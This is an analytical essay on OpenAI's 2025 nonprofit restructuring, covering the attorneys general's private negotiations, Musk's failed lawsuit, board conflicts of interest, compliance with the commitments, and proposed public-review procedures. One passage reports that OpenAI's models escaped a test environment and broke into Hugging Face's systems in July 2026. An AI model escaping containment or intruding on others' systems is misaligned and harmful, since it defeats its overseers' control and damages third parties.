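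OpenAI may soon have to disclose some of the missing information. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company submitted a confidential filing in June 2026 for a possible stock market listing. OpenAI would have to make that filing public before selling shares, and buyers would want to know how many new shares the warrant could create, because these would shrink their own stakes. They would have much less reason to ask about profit caps that no longer exist. Bonta, Jennings and OpenAI are probably still the only ones who could supply the figures for those caps. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets.

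## What the private talks won and what emerged afterwards

In November 2025, the month after the deal closed, the organizers of Not For Private Gain, who were among its best-informed critics, called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal. They still thought it "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission," but they thanked Jennings and Bonta for winning real concessions. Defenders of closed talks can fairly cite this, but it counts in favor of secrecy only if the private talks produced the improvement and the officials knew enough about OpenAI to judge what they were accepting.

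### Control, safety and the profit caps

The table uses Not For Private Gain's comparison on three points and adds OpenAI's outline of May 2025.

| | Structure until October 2025 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 outline | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit managed the business | Nonprofit had only a minority shareholder's powers | Nonprofit kept control of an unstated kind | Nonprofit alone appoints PBC directors and can remove them |
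| Safety decisions | Mission came before profit | Directors would at best balance the two | Left open | Directors consider only the mission, and a nonprofit committee can halt a release |
| Profit caps | Nonprofit owned everything above them | Not mentioned, with a reported stake of 9–19% | Removed, for a "substantial" stake | Removed, for 26% and a warrant |

The nonprofit got more control, stronger safety terms and a larger stake than the December 2024 plan offered. Compared with the structure it already had, it gave up management of the business and its claim to all profits above the investors' caps, while its position on safety stayed roughly the same. OpenAI had no right to the terms it proposed in December 2024, so improving on them is a low standard for judging the outcome.

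However, the old structure was stronger on paper than in practice. Obsolete, which strongly criticized the deal, pointed to OpenAI's string of scandals while the nonprofit was nominally in charge. Specific promises to an attorney general may be worth more than broad powers that a board rarely uses. Not For Private Gain accepted that Bonta and Jennings might watch OpenAI more closely than before, because the company has now made specific commitments to them and must meet with them regularly.

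The nonprofit's stake is harder to assess because OpenAI's value was rising so fast. The $30 billion stake reported in January 2025 was about 19 percent of the company's last completed valuation and about 9 percent of the one it was then seeking. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, those percentages would have been worth roughly $96 billion and $44 billion. So between $34 billion and $86 billion of the nonprofit's eventual $130 billion came from getting a bigger share of the company. Obsolete gave the negotiators too little credit when it wrote that the stake had beaten its prediction only because the valuation "skyrocketed." The nonprofit also kept control in the final deal, whereas the smaller stake was supposed to compensate it for losing control.

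Some of this gain may date from the last weeks of the talks. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit, or 20 percent at the same valuation. If that figure was firm, the nonprofit gained another $30 billion before closing. But it may have been a minimum, and Microsoft was negotiating its own share of the company at the time.

The attorneys general seem to have won nothing on the caps themselves. OpenAI announced in May that it would remove them, and it did. None of the 20 commitments that the two states obtained concerns the caps. The warrant may have been partial compensation for their removal, but neither office has said that it asked for one.

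### Why OpenAI changed its plan

OpenAI's largest retreat came on 5 May 2025, when it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. By then both attorneys general had been talking to the company for months. But Musk's group had also bid for the nonprofit's assets in February, and the coalition's petition and the open letter from former employees had followed in April. Musk was also suing OpenAI, and according to Obsolete, the judge had made clear that she could block the restructuring if he had the right to sue.

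OpenAI also had its own reason to leave the nonprofit in control. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain, which cites the report, notes that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the business, the power to appoint and remove PBC directors would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The attorneys general may therefore have won something OpenAI already wanted, but they made it binding, which a voluntary arrangement would not have been.

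The power to sue almost certainly mattered, because even a weak lawsuit could have lasted past OpenAI's end-of-year funding deadline. Two days after the closing, Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom."

OpenAI could make threats too. Obsolete noted that, despite Altman's assurance to Bonta, OpenAI's executives had been telling The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California. If they meant it, Bonta used some of his leverage to get OpenAI to promise to stay.

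Outside letters probably helped most on safety, where the final terms include a limited version of one of the open letter's proposals. In a May 2026 press release posted by the Economic Security Project, the coalition claims broader credit, saying it was one of the driving forces that pushed Bonta to investigate OpenAI's conflicts of interest and led the company to drop its first plan. The first claim is doubtful because Bonta's office sent OpenAI its questions nearly eight weeks before the coalition's first letter. Public Citizen has a better claim to having prompted the inquiry, because it urged Bonta to investigate in January 2024, before the earliest date the inquiry might have begun.

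The attorneys general got their strongest terms on safety, where they had pressed OpenAI publicly, and nothing on the profit caps, where they had not. This may not mean that publicity worked better than private bargaining. Investors cared far more about removing the caps than about the powers of a safety committee, so OpenAI might have made the same choices if every letter had stayed private.

Dated drafts of the agreement would help separate these causes. If the safety committee's power to halt a release was missing from an August draft but present in one from late September, the public letter of 5 September would look important. If the power was already in the August draft, private bargaining would deserve more of the credit. Neither office has published any drafts, and everyone who has described the talks had a reason to claim success.

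Even the drafts would not fully show what produced the terms, because the causes depended on one another. The letter writers couldn't block anything without the attorneys general. The attorneys general could threaten to sue more credibly because outside lawyers had published legal arguments and a federal judge was taking a similar case seriously. Private talks with a regulator who had no power to sue would probably have achieved very little. So the terms show that two officials with legal power and public support could move OpenAI a long way from its opening position, but they are weak evidence that the talks had to be private.

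### Musk's trial and how it ended

The day after the recapitalization closed, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal," Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported. Six months later the case went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion, Altman and Brockman to be removed, and earlier transactions to be unwound as needed, according to Local News Matters.

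On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury unanimously decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and threw out the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public (2026)). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). They also did not reach the claim against Microsoft (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)).

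The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the attorneys general were right. The testimony is still useful, because witnesses gave it under oath and faced hostile questions. But less of it concerned the 2025 deal than one might expect. Musk's lawyers had told the judge that the recapitalization was not a focus of the trial. When their expert discussed it and the removal of the profit caps came up, OpenAI asked to put the conclusions of the attorneys general before the jury. "We're in mud," the judge said, according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage for The Verge.

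OpenAI's closing argument also relied on the two offices. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the nonprofit had roughly $200 billion in assets and operated under the oversight of "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general," according to KTVU's *Live updates*. No written explanation of why those officials had accepted the deal was available to the jurors.

### What witnesses said about the nonprofit's assets

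Two law professors disagreed about whether OpenAI had treated its nonprofit fairly. David Schizer of Columbia, testifying for Musk, thought it had not, in the nonprofit's dealings with either its for-profit subsidiary or Microsoft. John Coates of Harvard, testifying for OpenAI, replied that Schizer had no quantitative analysis to support some of his opinions. Coates would rather the nonprofit had 30 percent of $200 billion than "a much larger share of a much smaller pie," Lopatto and Field (2026) reported.

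That is a good argument for having originally taken investors' money. It is less useful for judging the October 2025 restructuring, when the nonprofit exchanged a claim on a company that was already enormous. Neither professor seems to have put a value on that claim. Coates was right to ask Schizer for numbers, but the most important ones, such as the total of the profit caps, were not public.

The coalition said the trial record pointed to a "lack of accounting" for the nonprofit's assets. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant hired by OpenAI, testified a week later that he had traced Musk's donations and that OpenAI had used all of them for its mission. Both claims could be true, since Musk's donations were only a small part of what the nonprofit eventually owned.

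Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the recapitalization gave the nonprofit shares it could sell to fund work such as Alzheimer's research (Lopatto, 2026). Critics tend to overlook this benefit, but a claim on profits that may arrive in twenty years is much harder to turn into a grant. An appraiser could reasonably count the sellable shares in the deal's favor, and OpenAI very likely made the same point to the attorneys general.

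### Conflicts of interest and the board

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, about 15 percent of the value of the nonprofit's stake at the time. Employees' interests had also been capped, so he presumably stood to gain from removing the caps if OpenAI did very well. Musk's lawyers showed the jury a 2017 journal entry, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), in which Brockman had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence about a price that other people agreed on eight years later.

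Altman, who sits on the nonprofit's board, has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The critics' OpenAI Report Card puts his personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These include a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, from which OpenAI has discussed buying power.

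The critics' main example is Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after Bonta signed the MOU. Outsiders could have found this conflict without Musk's lawsuit, although the Report Card lists it among those that came out through the trial. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras named all three as investors on its own website and disclosed their ties in its application to sell shares to the public.

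The evidence about the board mostly concerned November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors fired Altman and then took him back. Musk's lawyer used texts that Altman exchanged that weekend with Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to question whether the board could really hire and fire executives, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. The coalition went further and asked whether Microsoft had "hand-picked" the new board. Nadella testified that Microsoft had suggested 14 names and that only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director. If so, "hand-picked" is an exaggeration, but Desmond-Hellmann was on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, when its interests were opposed to Microsoft's.

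In a recorded deposition, Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had fired Altman, described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, Piedmont Exedra reported. Altman's answers showed how odd the arrangement is. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he would ever fire himself as chief executive of the for-profit, Altman said he had "no current plans to do so."

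### Whether a hearing would have found it

Both attorneys general could have demanded documents and sworn answers in private, so the useful comparison is among what they probably had, what the public might have volunteered, and what OpenAI disclosed only when forced.

| Evidence | Regulators in 2025 | Public hearing | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's stake in OpenAI | Very likely had it, or could have asked | Unlikely to produce it | Probably not needed |
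| Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners | Probably knew of some | Could have raised the publicly known ones | Probably needed for a full list |
| Cerebras contract | Not yet signed | Could have raised the shareholdings only | Not needed |
| Brockman's journal | Unknown | Would not have produced it | Needed |
| Texts about the 2023 board | Unknown | Would not have produced them | Needed |
| Microsoft's 14 suggested directors | Unknown | Unlikely to produce them | Probably needed |
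| Former directors' doubts | Could have interviewed them | Likely, if they were willing to speak | Not needed |

A hearing alone would have added little to this list. The most dramatic exhibits came from private papers that nobody at OpenAI would have volunteered at a hearing, and they dealt with events from 2017 and 2023 rather than the price in 2025. The exception is the former directors, at least one of whom, Helen Toner, might well have appeared, since she had already signed a public letter about the restructuring.

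A duty to publish documents, like the one in California's hospital rules, would have done more. It would probably have revealed Brockman's stake six months before his testimony did, when Bonta could still act on it.

The attorneys general could also have easily obtained much of what Musk got by asking OpenAI for copies of every document it gave his lawyers. Perhaps they did, but neither has said so. Waiting for the trial itself would have meant missing the deadline for OpenAI's funding.

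Some of the conflicts were public knowledge before the deal closed. Watchdog groups had reported that Taylor, D'Angelo and another director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to benefit from its work. Bonta and Jennings still accepted a rule that lets the PBC's board decide which of its own members are independent. They very likely had the relevant facts and judged them acceptable. If so, better fact-finding would not have changed their decision, and the public still lacks their explanation for it.

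### Requests to reopen the deal

On 6 May 2026, during the trial, the coalition wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. It asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and wanted the nonprofit to receive whatever it was owed before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It also asked him to check whether the nonprofit's current structure protected it from conflicts of interest.

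Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta. This is the most serious charge to come out of the trial, because it could release Bonta from his promise not to object. But Bonta may already have known the facts that the trial made public. To prove the charge, someone would have to compare the trial exhibits with what OpenAI submitted in 2024 and 2025. Most of those submissions are secret, so the coalition can't prove that OpenAI misled Bonta, and OpenAI would have difficulty rebutting the charge in public.

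Later that month, the coalition wrote again about Cerebras. According to Russell, it asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of the contract from his office, and to compel the company to produce documents about the alleged conflicts. Bonta does not seem to have commissioned the valuation or answered either letter publicly, although his office confirmed in response to a records request that it was investigating OpenAI.

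Other officials turned to securities law. On 12 May 2026, Montana's Austin Knudsen and nine other state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings closely when it goes public. They wanted investors to see any conflicts of interest, material relationships and transactions involving executives. They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares because the funds own pooled investments that would include OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026)). The coalition sent the SEC its own request in July. The House Oversight Committee has also opened an investigation, according to the Report Card.

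Through these requests, the public may eventually learn more about OpenAI's conflicts of interest than it did from the charity review. But securities law is meant to protect people who buy shares. Disclosure of Altman's investments would come before investors decided whether to buy, but at least a year after the attorneys general had settled on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

### What outsiders could check a year later

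The value of what Bonta and Jennings won depends partly on whether anyone can tell if OpenAI is keeping its promises. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 commitments and found that much of the information needed to judge them was not public.

| Assessment | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
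| Uncertain | 1 |
| Deadline not yet reached | 2 |

The largest group, "presumed compliant", is the least informative because the rating mostly means that nobody outside has seen a sign of trouble. For example, OpenAI's leaders must meet the attorneys general regularly, but how often they meet and what they discuss are not public. The PBC must provide staff and resources to the nonprofit under a written agreement, which is not public either. Not For Private Gain rated that commitment potentially noncompliant because it could find no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

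The nonprofit has since met one of the two open deadlines. It had to appoint a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board, and it chose the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks early.

The trial provided the best evidence that the safety terms can work. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified that it had twice formally requested model delays and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but did not know when or why the committee had stepped in. If both delays came before October 2025, they show that the old arrangement worked but are weak evidence about the new one.

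Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." The PBC can reasonably employ the researchers. But the attorneys general had insisted on a nonprofit committee with power over the PBC's safety decisions, and Taylor, the chair of both boards, did not mention that role.

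In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. This would matter to both critics and defenders of the 2025 deal, because the committee's authority was the main thing the nonprofit kept. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing when, if ever, it informed the committee.

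The private agreement did not prevent later litigation. In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC over cybersecurity incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law and does not challenge the 2025 review.

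## Procedures that combine private talks with public review

Jennings and Bonta could have bargained with OpenAI in private, signed an agreement, and let the public examine it before it took effect. Outsiders would have had actual terms to comment on, and the attorneys general would have kept their bargaining position secret during the negotiations. Federal antitrust law has worked roughly this way since 1974.

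### Public comment on a signed agreement

The Tunney Act governs how the U.S. Department of Justice settles the civil antitrust cases it brings. Congress passed it after the Nixon administration settled a case against the conglomerate ITT, which had pledged $400,000 to support the Republicans. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group, nobody could prove at the time that the pledge was part of a bargain, because the White House, senior officials and ITT held all the evidence. Senator John Tunney complained of "negotiating sessions conducted in total isolation from the public eye."

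The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The department and the company negotiate in private. The department then files the proposed settlement in court and publishes it at least 60 days before it can take effect.
2. The department also publishes a competitive impact statement, which explains the case, the terms and their likely effects, and describes the alternatives it "actually considered."
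3. The company discloses its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except talks between its lawyers in the case and the department.
4. Anyone may comment for 60 days. The department publishes the comments and its response.
5. A judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The judge may hear witnesses and let outsiders join the case, but doesn't have to.

Under a similar rule for charities, Bonta would have had to say whether he had considered keeping OpenAI's profit caps or asking for more than 26 percent. OpenAI would have had to report Altman's conversation with Bonta, but not its lawyers' talks with his staff. OpenAI's forecasts and the lowest offer Bonta would have accepted could have stayed secret.

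Companies still settle under these rules. The American Antitrust Institute found that the department took 99 merger cases to court from fiscal year 2011 to 2020 and filed a settlement together with its complaint in 78 of them. But The Sling, an antitrust commentary site, says courts rubber-stamp such settlements "with rare exception." The best-known exception is Judge Stanley Sporkin's rejection of the department's first settlement with Microsoft, which an appeals court reversed in 1995.

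In 2004, Congress tried to make the review stricter by requiring judges to consider a settlement's effect on competition. The original act had let them ignore it, as *Mocking the Public Interest* (2012) explains. Courts remained deferential anyway, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *The Tunney Act Under the Spotlight*.

### What the HPE case revealed

A recent case shows what each part of the Tunney Act can do. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless networks, for $14 billion. It settled that June. Twenty attorneys general filed a comment criticizing both the terms and the way HPE's lobbyists had reportedly obtained them. The twenty included Bonta of California and Jennings of Delaware, whose offices were negotiating privately with OpenAI at the time. In the OpenAI talks, by contrast,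 nobody has shown that lobbyists overrode either office's staff, but both offices evidently saw the value of outside scrutiny when other officials had made the deal.

The comments improved the details. For example, the department and HPE dropped a clause that limited how many Juniper employees a competitor could hire. They kept the two main terms, a software license and the sale of an HPE business with about 0.1 percent of the market.

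Much more came out after 13 attorneys general, including Bonta, joined the case and questioned witnesses under oath. The department's antitrust staff had pressed for a far larger sale, and HPE had offered not to raise prices for a year, although the department had told the public that the only alternative it considered was a trial. HPE had also drafted the impact statement, and the department changed little of substance. The company's list of contacts left out meetings with a senior CIA official and a senior defense official.

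Judge P. Casey Pitts found that both the department and HPE had broken the disclosure rules. He still approved the settlement on 12 August 2026, 411 days after the two sides filed it. If he had refused, the department could have dropped its lawsuit, and the merger would have stood with no conditions.

Legal experts asked whether the Tunney Act still had any practical effect, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026). In The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision*, a law professor whose work the judge had cited accused the judge of misunderstanding his role. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta criticized "backroom dealings" and said his office was proud to have "stood up for government transparency."

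The judge's problem would have been worse in OpenAI's case because the attorneys general had not sued and so had no lawsuit to drop. If a judge had rejected the MOU, Bonta could have done nothing, and OpenAI could have restructured without the conditions he had won.

Other enforcers can be a stronger check on a settlement than a judge. When the Justice Department settled its case against the concert company Live Nation, 33 states and the District of Columbia refused to join the settlement and continued the trial. They won a jury verdict on 15 April 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict* (2026). OpenAI had to satisfy only two attorneys general, who coordinated.

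### A redacted appraisal and written reasons

An attorney general could also decide in private and explain the decision in public. As in California hospital sales, the company would ask to redact parts of her financial adviser's appraisal, and she would rule on the requests. On the day she announced her decision, she would publish the redacted appraisal with a statement of the facts she had found, the alternatives she had rejected and her reasons for judging the terms good enough.

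The company's forecasts, its investors' individual contracts and the offers that the two sides had exchanged would stay secret.

Redaction would hardly delay a deal, because lawyers could do the week or two of work while the talks continued. Maryland's review of CareFirst and Washington's review of Premera showed that regulators can rule on redactions and publish detailed reasons.

However, outsiders read the reasons too late to change the terms, so they can only judge the official and prepare for the next case. Officials may also leave out whatever makes them look bad, as the Justice Department did in the HPE case. Jennings could reduce that risk by publishing Moelis's report, with deletions, instead of a summary by her lawyers.

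Publishing reasons is also the only one of these procedures that either attorney general could still carry out in full for the 2025 deal. Bonta may want to wait until his current investigation of OpenAI ends.

### Court approval

Under a court-approval procedure, the attorney general and the charity would ask a judge to approve their agreement. They would file the terms and evidence that the price was fair. The judge would invite objections, hold a hearing if necessary, and then approve or reject the agreement. The filings would be public except for trade secrets that the judge agreed to seal. The negotiations would stay private unless the judge let someone question the negotiators.

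American courts already review many settlements negotiated on behalf of people who did not take part in the talks. The American Antitrust Institute lists class actions, bankruptcies and environmental cleanups as examples. It also cites *Shepherd Park Citizens Association v. General Cinema Beverages*, a 1990 case in which a District of Columbia court reviewed an attorney general's antitrust settlement. The court had to consider how thorough the investigation was, how strong the defenses were and whether the parties might have colluded. A judge could consider the same questions about the OpenAI agreement without forecasting the company's profits.

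The length of a court review is hard to predict. An unopposed settlement might take a few months, while the HPE case took more than a year because so many states objected.

To make this work for charities, a legislature would have to fix two weaknesses. First, the deal would have to wait for the judge's decision, as health conversions do in Delaware. Otherwise, if the judge refused, the charity would have the deal without the conditions. Second, the judge would need to hear from someone who opposed the agreement, because an attorney general and a charity want the same result by the time they go to court together. In the HPE case, the most useful evidence came from the states, which had lawyers, subpoenas and a reason to look for flaws.

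### A 60-day comment period for OpenAI

If California and OpenAI had published the MOU when they signed it on 27 October 2025 and allowed 60 days for comments, the comment period would have ended on 26 December. Bonta's staff would then have had five days, including a weekend, to read the comments, settle any changes with OpenAI and let the restructuring close by OpenAI's funding deadline of 31 December.

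| Timetable | Terms public | Comments end | Days left before 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 28 October | No comment period | 64 |
| 60 days from signing | 27 October | 26 December | 5 |
| 30 days from signing | 27 October | 26 November | 35 |
| 60 days, with the MOU signed on 2 October | 2 October | 1 December | 30 |

A full Tunney Act review would have missed the deadline by months. In the HPE case, the Justice Department published its response to comments about ten weeks after the comment period ended, with a government shutdown in between. At that pace, Bonta would have replied to comments in early March 2026. An OpenAI review as long as HPE's would have ended on 12 December 2026.

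But signing only 25 days earlier would have left room for 60 days of comments and a month to deal with them. The attorneys general had been studying OpenAI's outline since May, so they could have aimed to sign in early October if they had planned on a comment period from the start. OpenAI would also have had a strong reason to hurry.

Another solution is to let the deal close before the review ends. American Action Forum's *Updating the Tunney Act* explains that merging companies often close during a Tunney Act review, and that judges are then reluctant to undo the merger. HPE and Juniper were already combining their businesses in January 2026, when Judge Pitts refused to make them stop.

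OpenAI's deal would have been easier to correct after closing, at least on price. OpenAI could have promised to issue the nonprofit up to 3 percent more of the company, worth about $15 billion at closing, if the attorneys general found after the comment period that the nonprofit had received too little. Investors would have known the most their stakes could shrink, and the funding could have gone ahead. Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed, might have objected because the extra shares would have diluted its stake. Removing the profit caps would have been much harder to reverse, because new investors would have bought shares on the understanding that the caps were gone.

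### Proposals for new rules

Assembly Bill 501, the first bill aimed at OpenAI's restructuring, would have banned it. Diane Papan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, introduced the bill on 24 March 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill covered startup nonprofits with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. It would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total and from becoming for-profit corporations. Marcus, who signed a petition for the bill, wrote in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit* that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had also signed it.

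Ten days later, Papan replaced the entire text with provisions on aircraft liens, Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported. The governor signed AB 501 on 27 September 2026 as a law on lawsuits and liens, according to GovBuddy's *AB 501* (2026).

The most detailed proposal came after the restructuring. On 1 December 2025 Poornima Ramarao, the mother of the former OpenAI researcher Suchir Balaji, filed a California ballot measure on nonprofit research organizations that had become or created for-profit companies. It would have set up a seven-member state board to define what such organizations owed the public and to hold hearings on each of them every year. The amended text, by Ramarao (2026), in *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act*, combines several of the procedures above:

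- An agreement like the MOU would have the force of law.
- Changing it would require 60 days' public notice and the consent of the attorney general, the new board and a court.
- A nonprofit could not give up control of its company unless a court found that it had received fair value or the nonprofit paid a special fee.
- The board would have to explain its standards in writing, including why it rejected other proposals.
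- At most one person could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company.

OpenAI would have had to replace most of one board or the other. The 60-day notice, however, applied only to changes in an agreement, so it would have helped the public the next time OpenAI wanted different terms but not with the original agreement.

Ballotpedia (2025) reported that Alexander Oldham filed two more measures the same day. One would have created a commission to license AI companies. The other would have required public benefit AI companies and nonprofits to prove that they benefit the public. Its official summary, quoted in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, covers those incorporated "under California law," which would leave out OpenAI's Delaware nonprofit. One of the measures filed that winter would have let a commission revoke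 nonprofit conversions, according to CalMatters.

Such campaigns are hard to fund. The average California initiative campaign cost nearly $8.5 million in 2024. Ramarao's campaign published an open letter asking Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for money, which would have helped OpenAI argue that its rivals were behind the criticism. In February 2026, the attorney general's office issued the official title and summary for the campaign's measure, a step that comes before collecting signatures. There is no report that this measure or either of Oldham's qualified for the November ballot.

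Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Antitrust Accountability and Transparency Act in 2026 to strengthen the Tunney Act. The bill, which has not become law, addresses the weaknesses that the HPE case exposed, but it doesn't cover charities. Merging companies would have to keep their businesses separate for 90 days during the review. The government would have to give 45 days' notice before dropping a case, and state attorneys general could usually take it over.

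### Whether late comments help or weaken the deal

American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, opposes much of Klobuchar's bill. It argues that companies will make fewer offers if they must later disclose them all, and that agencies with small budgets will then have to go to trial or give up. A company may also offer less in private so that it has something left to concede during the comment period, as it might before a hearing held late in the process. If OpenAI had been willing to give the nonprofit 28 percent and expected public pressure to add 2 points to any deal, it would first have agreed to 26 percent.

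Critics of private deals have the opposite worry, that public comments on a signed agreement are a formality. Officials who have spent a year on a deal will defend it. The main terms of the HPE settlement stayed in place despite objections from senators, former Justice Department staff and twenty attorneys general.

Both objections are reasonable, but they can't both be strong objections to the same procedure, because a comment period that never changes anything gives companies no reason to hold back. Companies have long been willing to settle under the Tunney Act's weak review, but that is little evidence of how they would behave if judges regularly refused to approve settlements.

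An attorney general could limit both problems by announcing in advance what would make her reopen an agreement. She could reopen it for new facts or errors in the valuation, such as a warrant term her adviser had misread, but not because a thousand people wrote to say 26 percent was too low. OpenAI could then have made its best offer in private without expecting to have to raise it after public review, and real mistakes found by the public could still have been fixed.
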